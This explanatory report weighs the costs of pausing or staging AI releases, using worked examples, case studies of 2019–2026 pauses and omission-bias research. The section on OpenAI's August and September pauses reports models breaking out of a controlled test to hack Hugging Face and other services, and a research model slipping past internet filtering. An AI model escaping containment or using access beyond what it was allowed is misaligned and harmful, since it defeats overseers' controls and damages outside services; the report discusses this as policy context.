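# Counting the costs of delay when deciding whether to pause AI

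## What does it mean to treat a delay as an action?

A company that has finished training a large language model has to decide when to release it. It can release the model to everyone today, release it to a few hundred testers first and everyone else later, or keep it in-house for six months and continue testing. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems face some version of this choice with every new model. Governments face it too, since they can forbid a release or set conditions on it.

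Arguments for waiting usually start from what the model might do after release, such as helping a criminal write malicious software. But waiting also has consequences. People who would have used the model go without it, and the problems it would have eased continue for another six months. Treating the delay as an action means asking who ends up better or worse off because of it, as people already do with a release. Asking this does not settle whether the company should wait, although people on both sides of the debate about pausing AI sometimes write as if it did.

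### Pauses, moratoriums, staged releases and pacing

A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing some class of AI systems, whether the developers choose it or someone imposes it on them. A moratorium is a pause imposed by a law or an agreement, with or without an end date. Both words appear in the best-known proposal for a pause, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale technological risks. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Signatories of a 2025 statement from the same institute want a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until it has strong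 public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It is harder to estimate the losses from a moratorium that ends on a condition instead of a date, because nobody knows how long it will last.

Staged release means giving access to a system in steps and widening it as evidence of safety comes in. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, first so that findings from it could guide decisions about the larger ones, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (OpenAI, 2019) explains. According to Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the time between stages is for watching how malicious users behave and studying possible harms, and serious research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can cut that time short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable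 Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, leaked 12 days later. Developers still use staged release. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to businesses first, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word this way in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and says that it does not mean halting training. *How to pace the US frontier*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, uses the word more broadly and counts a temporary pause as the simplest method of pacing.

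The losses from a delay depend heavily on whether it affects a model's training or its deployment. Delaying deployment withholds a model that already exists, so the losses start on the first day, while delaying training postpones future models but leaves current products available. The 2023 letter was about training, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) made clear that people could keep using systems already on the market. The AI Futures Project describes one version of a pause in which companies would devote all their computing power to serving customers with existing models. Anthropic's recent delay also left existing products available. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off the first and longest phase of training its next model from November to January.

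In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) divides the time until launch into two periods: the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is technically ready, and any deliberate wait after that. A month added to either period postpones the benefits by a month, but Bostrom expects a month added to the second to improve safety more, at least early on, because researchers can then examine the actual system and not just its predecessors.

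### Putting numbers on a wait

Return to the company with its finished model, and suppose the model helps doctors catch diagnoses they would otherwise miss. In general use it would prevent ten deaths a month. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A counterfactual is what would have happened under a different choice. If the company waits, and rival products prevent six of those ten deaths anyway, its delay results in four deaths a month, or 24 over six months. Ignoring the rivals would give a figure of 60. Preventing those 24 deaths is a forgone benefit, meaning a good that would have occurred, or occurred sooner, without the delay. The delay cost is the sum of all forgone benefits and all harms that continue or arise because of the wait. An analyst could count the 24 deaths as either a forgone benefit or a continuing harm, but not both.

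Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. If engineers spend six months testing this model instead of building another product that would have earned $3 million, the opportunity cost of their time is $3 million.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose an immediate release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people, which is 50 expected deaths. If six months of testing would halve that chance, waiting would save 25 expected lives and lose 24. The totals are so close that a small error in any input could change which option is better. If the rivals had prevented only five deaths a month, the delay would have lost 30 lives, and immediate release would have been better.

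Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, a benefit of 100 counts as about 97 if it comes in a year and about 74 if it comes in ten. This makes little difference over a six-month wait, but a great deal when someone claims that the benefits will last for centuries.

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life weighted by how good it is, with full health scoring 1. A patient who gains five years at a quality of 0.6 gains 3 QALYs. Counting QALYs instead of lives can change the answer. Suppose the 24 patients are elderly and would gain 3 QALYs each, while the accident's victims are people of all ages who would lose 30 each. Delay would then lose 72 QALYs and save 750, about ten times as many, though the options were nearly tied when counted in lives.

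The value of a statistical life is the amount a society will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the 24 deaths come to $240 million, which the company could compare with the cost of testing.

### Three claims that people run together

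The sentence "delay costs lives" can carry any of three claims. The accounting claim is that forgone benefits belong in the accounts when someone compares waiting with releasing. The equivalence claim is that they weigh as much as equal harms that someone causes. The verdict is that delay is therefore wrong on balance. Laid out in steps, the full argument runs like this:

1. If the company waits, some people will suffer losses that a release would have spared them.
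2. A sound comparison includes the foreseeable losses under every option.
3. So the losses from waiting belong in the accounts (the accounting claim).
4. A loss that someone fails to prevent weighs as much as an equal loss that someone causes (the equivalence claim).
5. The losses from waiting are larger than the losses that waiting prevents.
6. Nothing else, such as consent, a promise or the side effects of the delay, overrides that comparison.
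7. So the company should not wait (the verdict).

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. The verdict also depends on steps 4, 5 and 6, and a person can accept step 3 while rejecting any of those.

Let *F* be the losses from waiting, *R* the losses that waiting prevents, and *w* the weight of a loss someone merely fails to prevent, where a loss someone causes has a weight of 1. For now, release is treated as the act, so *w* applies to *F*. The accounting claim is that *w* is greater than zero, and the equivalence claim is that *w* equals 1. Neither is enough for the verdict, which requires *w* × *F* to be greater than *R* and step 6 to be granted. In the example, *F* is 24 and *R* is 25, so even a person who accepts full equivalence should narrowly favour waiting. A person who sets *w* at one half still counts every forgone life, but gives them a total weight of 12 and so favours waiting by a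 wide margin.

Rejecting equivalence does not justify every delay, either. Without the rival products, *F* rises to 60. Even at half weight that is 30, which is more than 25, so the conclusion against waiting holds even though step 4 is false. Step 4 is therefore stronger than the argument needs. Someone who defends a delay only on the grounds that withholding a benefit is less bad than causing harm still has to say how much less bad it is, and then compare the totals using that weight.

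Bostrom argues for step 2 by contrasting two analogies. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. A person who declines to play roulette loses nothing, whereas a patient who declines surgery still has the disease. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. The surgery analogy supports the accounting claim well but supports step 6 much less, because the patient consents and risks only one life, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking everyone's.

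The same paper shows how easily an account of costs can slide into a verdict. In its simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless the launch kills everybody. Launching then raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%. At a risk of 90%, the expected remainder is one tenth of 1,400, or 140 years, which is still more than 40. The 97% threshold is a break-even point for a single quantity, and it counts only people who are alive now. Yet Bostrom heads the tables of such thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", which is the language of step 7. He later qualifies this by saying that the discussion does not by itself imply particular policies. Nobody fully controls the timing, and an attempt at a pause might drive the work underground or bring in money for safety research. The preface to an online copy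 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that anyone looking for the best timeline all things considered would have to weigh other important factors.

People who agree that the benefits count still reach different verdicts. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits and that building it too fast would be reckless. A later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives those benefits as one of three reasons against stopping or pausing, but still concludes that companies should slow down. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes that passage and wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. They disagree mostly about step 5. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, while Amodei seems to expect that less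 than this would achieve much of the reduction in risk.

### Which option is the action?

So far release has been the company's action and waiting its default, but that is a choice of description. Suppose the company's software will publish the model at midnight unless an engineer cancels. Then waiting requires an action, and release happens if nobody intervenes. The patients and the risk of an accident are the same in both cases.

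The timer makes no difference to anyone who gives full weight to both kinds of loss, because waiting loses 24 lives and releasing loses 25 either way. But it reverses the answer for anyone who sets *w* at one half. If the model is locked by default, the 24 lives lost through waiting count as 12 and the 25 lost through release count in full, so the company should wait. If the timer is running, cancelling it causes the loss of 24 lives, while letting the release go ahead only fails to prevent the loss of 25, which count as 12.5, so the company should release.

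A defender of the lower weight can answer that the timer makes no difference, because the company built the model and set the clock, so a release at midnight is still its own doing. That seems right, but it means that the default depends on something deeper than who presses the button, and the defender has to explain what. People who call a pause an interference with progress have to explain this too, since they also assume a normal course of events for the pause to interrupt. Economists call the course of events against which they measure an option's costs and benefits its baseline, and much of the disagreement about delay is about which baseline to use. People also tend to judge harm from inaction less severely than equal harm from action, a tendency known as omission bias, so whichever option is labeled "doing nothing" may be judged more leniently.

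Whether a delay looks like an action can also depend on who imposes it. A company that holds back its own model looks like someone declining to give a gift, while a government that imposes an equally long delay on a willing company and its willing customers looks more like it is taking something away. A person who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help may therefore judge the moratorium more harshly than the voluntary pause.

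The 2023 letter describes the choice both ways. Its signatories asked laboratories to pause, which treats continued training as the default and the pause as the intervention. They also wrote that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue training.

Regulation can settle by rule whether release or delay needs defending. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate", under which regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise the deployment of high-risk models, and could demand more tests or safeguards if the results fell short. A finished model would stay unreleased until regulators approved it. The United States came close to this arrangement in the summer of 2026. At the government's request, OpenAI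 limited its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, but it opposed any permanent requirement for such previews, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*. The public got access in July, after what Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, describes as the first clearance of an American frontier model through a government access process. OpenAI tolerated a delay of some weeks, but a permanent requirement would make every later model wait for permission, and release would always be the step that needed defending.

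## How have AI pauses and staged releases counted the cost of waiting?

AI companies held systems back years before any government asked them to. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because its staff feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the smallest version in February 2019, two intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November, nine months after announcing it.

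OpenAI did consider what people were missing. Its report on the release lists uses such as completing code, correcting grammar, playing games and answering medical questions. It doesn't estimate how much they were worth, so a reader cannot tell whether the public lost a great deal or almost nothing by going nine months without the full model. Almost nothing seems the better guess, since GPT-2 tended to wander off its subject after a few paragraphs. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own copy of the full-size model, so anyone content with the copy waited about six months instead of nine. This reduced both the losses from OpenAI's delay and any protection the delay was giving.

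In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic also delayed its first product, the first version of its model Claude, by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. People who wanted a chatbot could get one from a rival, so most of the loss probably fell on Anthropic itself.

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 never took place. Its signatories briefly addressed lost benefits, writing that humanity could enjoy an "AI summer" by benefiting from existing systems while society adapted. For a pause on training, that answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it leaves out the benefits the next models would have added. For OpenAI, those benefits may have been small, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would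 not be for some time. A developer loses little from a pause on work it had no plans to do, but such a pause also prevents little.

### What would anyone do with the extra time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learn about the risks of later systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

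This argument is about *R*, the losses that waiting prevents. If a pause prevents no losses, even a small forgone benefit is enough to count against it. But the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and lawmakers to use it to work on regulators, liability rules and public funding for safety research. Much of that did not require a more capable model. Amodei writes that more time for public deliberation would be good, which was as true in 2023 as it is now. His argument is stronger against pausing for alignment research than against pausing at all.

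Amodei acknowledges what could be lost by waiting. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He would still accept a slowdown of a year or two, which is a sizeable part of that period, though trials and hospitals also affect how soon a treatment reaches patients. He does not estimate how many people a slowdown would put in his father's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential and asserts, more than he argues, that it will turn out well if everyone does their job. This criticism matters because a benefit counts as a cost of delay only to the extent that it would have come without the delay.

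Amodei also signed a July 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter delays nothing, and its only direct cost is the work of building the tools. The costs will be harder to count if somebody uses those tools.

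In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The company could still sell the model from the first day, so the loss would fall on whoever benefits from its successors. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a commercial release that poses an unacceptable risk, which would affect customers immediately. The losses from these two measures would need to be counted separately.

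Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is also a cost of delay. His final reason is his belief that companies can build AI safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services. A few weeks later OpenAI found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It slowed Astra's development, expanded testing and halted internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

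The pause OpenAI announced on August 18, which most headlines described as lasting two weeks, stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time. Reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, stopped for two weeks on the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no end date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many research jobs involving Astra or hacking would also stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued. Most of the cost probably comes from the parts of the pause without an end date.

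OpenAI did report its own costs. It said that it had "incurred great cost" in putting the new safeguards in place, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Outside experts had estimated that the computing for its investigation of the hack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The safeguards also add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, which may matter more than the pause. If computing power limits the work, the extra 20% adds two weeks to every ten weeks of that training for as long as the safeguards remain in place. The new monitoring could also cause delays that nobody can know in advance, because staff must pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

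None of these figures measures the effect on users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the need to keep monitoring, alignment and security ahead of the risks, and does not discuss what customers would lose if future models arrived later. That omission is understandable for a two-week pause, since existing products stayed available, but it is a larger gap for a training run on hold indefinitely. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

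Critics asked Amodei's question about the extra time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use it for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing, and that frontier AI development needed predictable, verifiable pacing, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. If he is right, the developers were delaying without getting much of the intended benefit. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but neither was stopping.

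OpenAI paused again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause to an incident on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that day and resumed on October 1. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company later decided frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. This restriction has no end date, so if it slows training or makes the resulting models less useful, that cost will continue long after the 11-day pause.

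### A six-week delay that may postpone very little

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first phase of training its next model, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The downside he has in mind is falling behind competitors.

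The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous AI capabilities would arrive, and its median was two to three days. Lifland, who reports the figure, says the modelling probably understates the delay slightly.

The forecasters get such figures by simulating AI progress with and without a given policy and comparing the dates on which AI reaches a milestone. Because nobody knows how fast research will go, they repeat this under many different assumptions and report the median, though the results usually vary widely.

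The result is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. During the six weeks its researchers can go on testing ideas with the models they have, and whatever they learn goes into the run when it starts in January. What the company mainly loses is the extra help that a newer model would have given them in the meantime. A rough calculation, much simpler than the forecasters' model, shows how six weeks can shrink to days. Suppose that having the new model six weeks sooner would have made research 6% faster over that period. Doing without it then costs 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. (The 6% is invented.)

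The same forecasters expect much more from waiting periods, even short ones:

| Policy | Length | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period that Anthropic is trying | 14 days for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Waiting period that Amodei proposes as law | 60 to 90 days for each new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

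A 14-day wait is a third as long as Anthropic's training delay, but it applies to every new model, and each model helps build the next, so the lost time adds up. Both rows also use favourable assumptions. In the first, Anthropic continues its experiment throughout the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. In the second, the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

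It therefore helps to distinguish the announced delay, which is how long a company postpones some piece of work, from the achieved delay, which is how much later a capability arrives in the world. For Anthropic's training run, the announced delay was about 42 days and the achieved delay two or three. If the benefits of AI depend on the same capabilities as the dangers, losses should be calculated from the achieved delay. Assuming that advanced AI would prevent all of the world's 170,000 daily deaths, Anthropic's delay would account for between 340,000 and 510,000 deaths, whereas using the announced delay would give about 7 million. Even the lower estimate is far too high unless the AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived.

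Supporters of the delay cannot claim that it postpones danger by six weeks either, but they can count the security work done in that time. Engineers get the full 42 days to protect the weights from theft before there is a new model to steal, however little the delay slows AI overall. The forecasters' estimate measures only that slowdown, which was just part of the delay's purpose.

Even the announced figure depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders, without offering evidence, whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks refining those models anyway. In that case the pause would have changed almost nothing. Another commenter, who also offers no evidence, replies that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose it if the company were using the announcement as cover.

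Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if the more careful company moves quickly, but only a 60% chance if somebody else does, which would make stopping unilaterally a bad bet. The argument is sound given those numbers, which are only illustrative. But people on his side sometimes overlook that if rivals would soon build the same thing, a company that stops also deprives the public of very little. It is inconsistent to argue both that a lone pause is pointless because of competitors and that it deprives patients of cures.

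Along with the training delay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse improved. Unlike the training delay, this hold keeps finished models from people who could be using them now. The hold alone doesn't stop Anthropic from using those models in its own research, so it may do little to slow the growth of capabilities. It ends when the filters are good enough, so the loss from waiting is still unknown.

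### From a worldwide ban to no delay at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international ban on developing one. If they are right, a ban would forgo the benefits of weaker, safer systems that the same rules would catch. The cures that superintelligence might have brought would not count as a loss, because nobody would have lived to receive them. Yudkowsky acknowledged and accepted a medical loss from weaker systems in a 2023 essay for *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that he might allow one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but that he would drop it if it complicated the ban.

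The conclusion depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of catastrophe. At 95%, the forgone benefits hardly matter, but at 1% they matter a great deal.

Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, says in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. She adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow development unintentionally, which she also considers a minor error. Her argument relies heavily on her assumption that a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time.

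At the other extreme, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives". That would include a two-week pause to fix a security hole. He also called deaths a form of murder if they could have been prevented by an AI that people stopped from existing. He equates these losses with killing without saying how many lives would be lost, how long a slowdown he means or what AI would have done for the people in question.

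Whether Grace or Andreessen is right depends on how much a pause would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. On the assumptions most favorable to Andreessen, AI would end all of those deaths and a one-year pause would delay that by a full year, so 62 million more people would die. The catastrophe would kill about 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the pause breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three quarters of a percentage point. Someone who expects a year of safety work to lower it by several points should side with Grace, although "minuscule" seems the wrong word for a possible 62 million deaths. Someone who thinks the whole risk is a tenth of a point should at least agree with Andreessen that a pause would lose more lives than it saves. If AI would prevent only some of the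 deaths, or the pause would delay it by less than a year, the break-even point falls.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects on other grounds. He is content for companies to slow down voluntarily, but wants them held in check by product liability rather than a system of government approval, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Of the fears about AI, he says, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that when Amodei published his plan for legislation, Sacks called it regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own advantage. The cost Sacks points to is therefore weaker competition, which could result even if the delay harmed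 no patients.

Like Sacks, Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would have the government require every company to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. But he agrees with Sacks on little else, because he wants regulators to be tougher and distrusts an industry that designs its own oversight. How well the charge fits depends on the rule. Audits cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, but a waiting period for the most capable models would bind the leading companies first, including Anthropic.

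The newsletter *Stratechery* objects to regulation mainly because it would reduce freedom. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the author finds a national or global regime for regulating intelligence so off-putting that he would rather take the risk: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." No count of lives saved and lost could answer this objection, which is to coercion rather than delay. It applies to a moratorium but not to a company that delays its own model.

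### The cases side by side

| Case | What had to wait | How long | Costs of waiting that its backers mention | Costs without an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the three larger versions | Up to nine months; about six for users of the outside copy | A list of useful applications | What people lost by not having them |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months proposed; none achieved | None from existing systems, which stay in use | Benefits of the models that would have come next |
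| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No period | None, since it asks only for the tools | The cost of any later slowdown |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning; research on Astra and hacking | Two weeks for part of it; no end date for the rest | Engineering work and extra computing | Later arrival of new models for users |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Reasons concern containment | Later arrival of new models; effects of training without the internet |
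| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks announced; a median of two to three days achieved, by the AI Futures Project's estimate | Lost ground against competitors | Later arrival of the model's benefits |
| Anthropic's hold on general release, November 2026 | Public access to new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | AI's benefits in general | What people go without during the hold |
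| Amodei's proposed waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to build better ones | 60 to 90 days at first | AI's benefits and the risk that authoritarian states get ahead, both as reasons against a full stop | Benefits that later models would have brought sooner |

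## Do people judge harm from inaction more leniently?

OpenAI and Anthropic both described what they lost through their recent delays, but neither estimated what the public lost. This may be only because such losses are hard to estimate. Another possible explanation is omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful inaction more leniently than harmful action. Psychologists have studied it since about 1990, mostly by asking people to judge short stories about vaccines, accidents and petty cheating. If it also affects how people think about AI, they may be giving little weight to the losses from a pause without having decided to.

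### A vaccine that can kill

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children, and participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wanted the child to live should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. According to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), most participants set their limit well below 9. Their limits averaged about 5, and some would accept no deaths at all.

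An answer of 5 implies that *w*, the weight of a loss that someone merely fails to prevent, is one half, because the parent treats 10 deaths from flu as no worse than 5 from the vaccine. A parent who accepts no vaccine deaths gives flu deaths no weight, so *w* is zero. The average of 5 covers only the reluctant participants, so *w* was higher for the group as a whole.

Participants became more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that some children belonged to a "risk group" for death from the vaccine, although no test could identify those children and the overall death rate was the same. Learning of a risk group for death from the flu had no such effect, according to the study's reprint, *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2000). If this carries over to AI, uncertainty about whom a released model might harm will make people more cautious about release, but equal uncertainty about whom it might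 save will not make them more eager for it.

But omission bias shrank sharply when participants heard that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. So people seem reluctant partly because they would be harming one child to save another, not only because they would be acting. Releasing an AI involves the same kind of trade-off, since the patients it would save and the victims of an accident would mostly be different people.

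### Doing harm by keeping quiet

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tested moral judgments more directly in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that the house salad dressing will make Lendl ill. John recommends the dressing in some endings, while in another Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. In a second story, a witness to a traffic accident protects the guilty driver either by lying to the police or by telling them nothing.

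Of 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and 39 rated the witness's silence as less immoral than her lie. Only one student rated an omission as worse. Most of those who judged John's silence less harshly said they did so because it did less to cause the illness.

But someone who acts may also seem more determined to do harm. In a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it, so his intention is the same whether he recommends it or says nothing. Of 35 students who agreed that the intention was equal in at least one of the stories, 12 still judged an omission more leniently. That is about a third, down from two thirds in the first experiment, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

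Another of their experiments is more like a decision about AI, because nobody in the scenario wants to hurt anyone. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. The researchers also tested a version with the two percentages swapped. Forty-eight participants rated treating and not treating on a scale from -100 to 100, imagining themselves as a physician, a patient and a public health official. On average, they rated inaction 16 points higher than action. The gap was widest for the official, at 23 points, but the differences between the roles were not statistically significant.

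Even so, the bias rarely led participants to choose the more dangerous option. They preferred doing nothing in 13% of comparisons where treatment was safer, and preferred treatment in 2% of those where doing nothing was safer. A bias of this size could change the decision in the invented example where waiting leads to 24 deaths and prevents 25, but it probably wouldn't matter much if one option were clearly better.

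It is unclear whether officials are more prone to the bias than other people. Scientific American's *Which Flu Risk Would You Take?* describes an online study in which 2,400 people considered a flu with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance. They were more likely to decline the vaccine, the riskier choice, when deciding for themselves than when deciding for others as a parent, physician or medical director. This suggests that responsibility for other people can weaken the bias, although the 23-point gap may indicate the opposite.

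### How large is the effect?

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the tennis and traffic experiment after preregistering it, which means recording their methods and predictions before collecting data. The original students had read all the endings side by side, and critics doubted that the effect would appear without that comparison. Jamison and colleagues therefore showed each of 313 Americans only one ending per story. Participants still rated harmful acts as more immoral than harmful omissions, by a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average). They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act. But they saw more intention in the act too, although John has the same thoughts in every ending. Some of the leniency toward omissions may therefore come from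 people assuming less malice when John stays silent.

The best summary of the research is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an overall effect of *g* = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose people give harmful acts an average of 60 out of 100 for wrongness and harmful omissions 51, with a standard deviation of 20. Then *g* is 9 divided by 20, or 0.45. (These ratings are invented.)

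If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.45 means a randomly chosen rating of an act will be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of an omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. At the ends of the confidence interval, the figures are about 54% and 71%, so the asymmetry could be anywhere from barely noticeable to fairly strong.

*g* measures the gap between ratings relative to the disagreement among raters, so it isn't a discount on lives. If everybody agreed that letting 100 people die was as bad as killing 99, *w* would be 0.99, but *g* would be enormous because the raters' disagreement would be zero. The vaccine experiment comes much closer to measuring *w*.

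The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so it may influence how people judge a company after something goes wrong more than whether the company releases its model. Tests for publication bias, which arises when positive findings are more likely to be published than null ones, gave mixed results. The effect remained after most of the corrections, but Yeung and colleagues had too few samples to firmly establish when it is stronger or weaker.

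Participants judging stories also have no money at stake, so Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had people play for money in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*. In one version of their game, a player could gain 40 units by pressing a button that took 120 from a victim, and either of two other players could then undo the loss at their own expense. Players who had watched the harm happen could pay to fine those responsible. They tended to fine the player who took the money more heavily than the players who failed to undo the loss, but they often fined both. The preference for punishing the act persisted when the researchers changed the game so that two acts and only one omission produced the harm. It came from a substantial minority of players, while many others considered it equally fair to punish both.

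### Is it really a bias?

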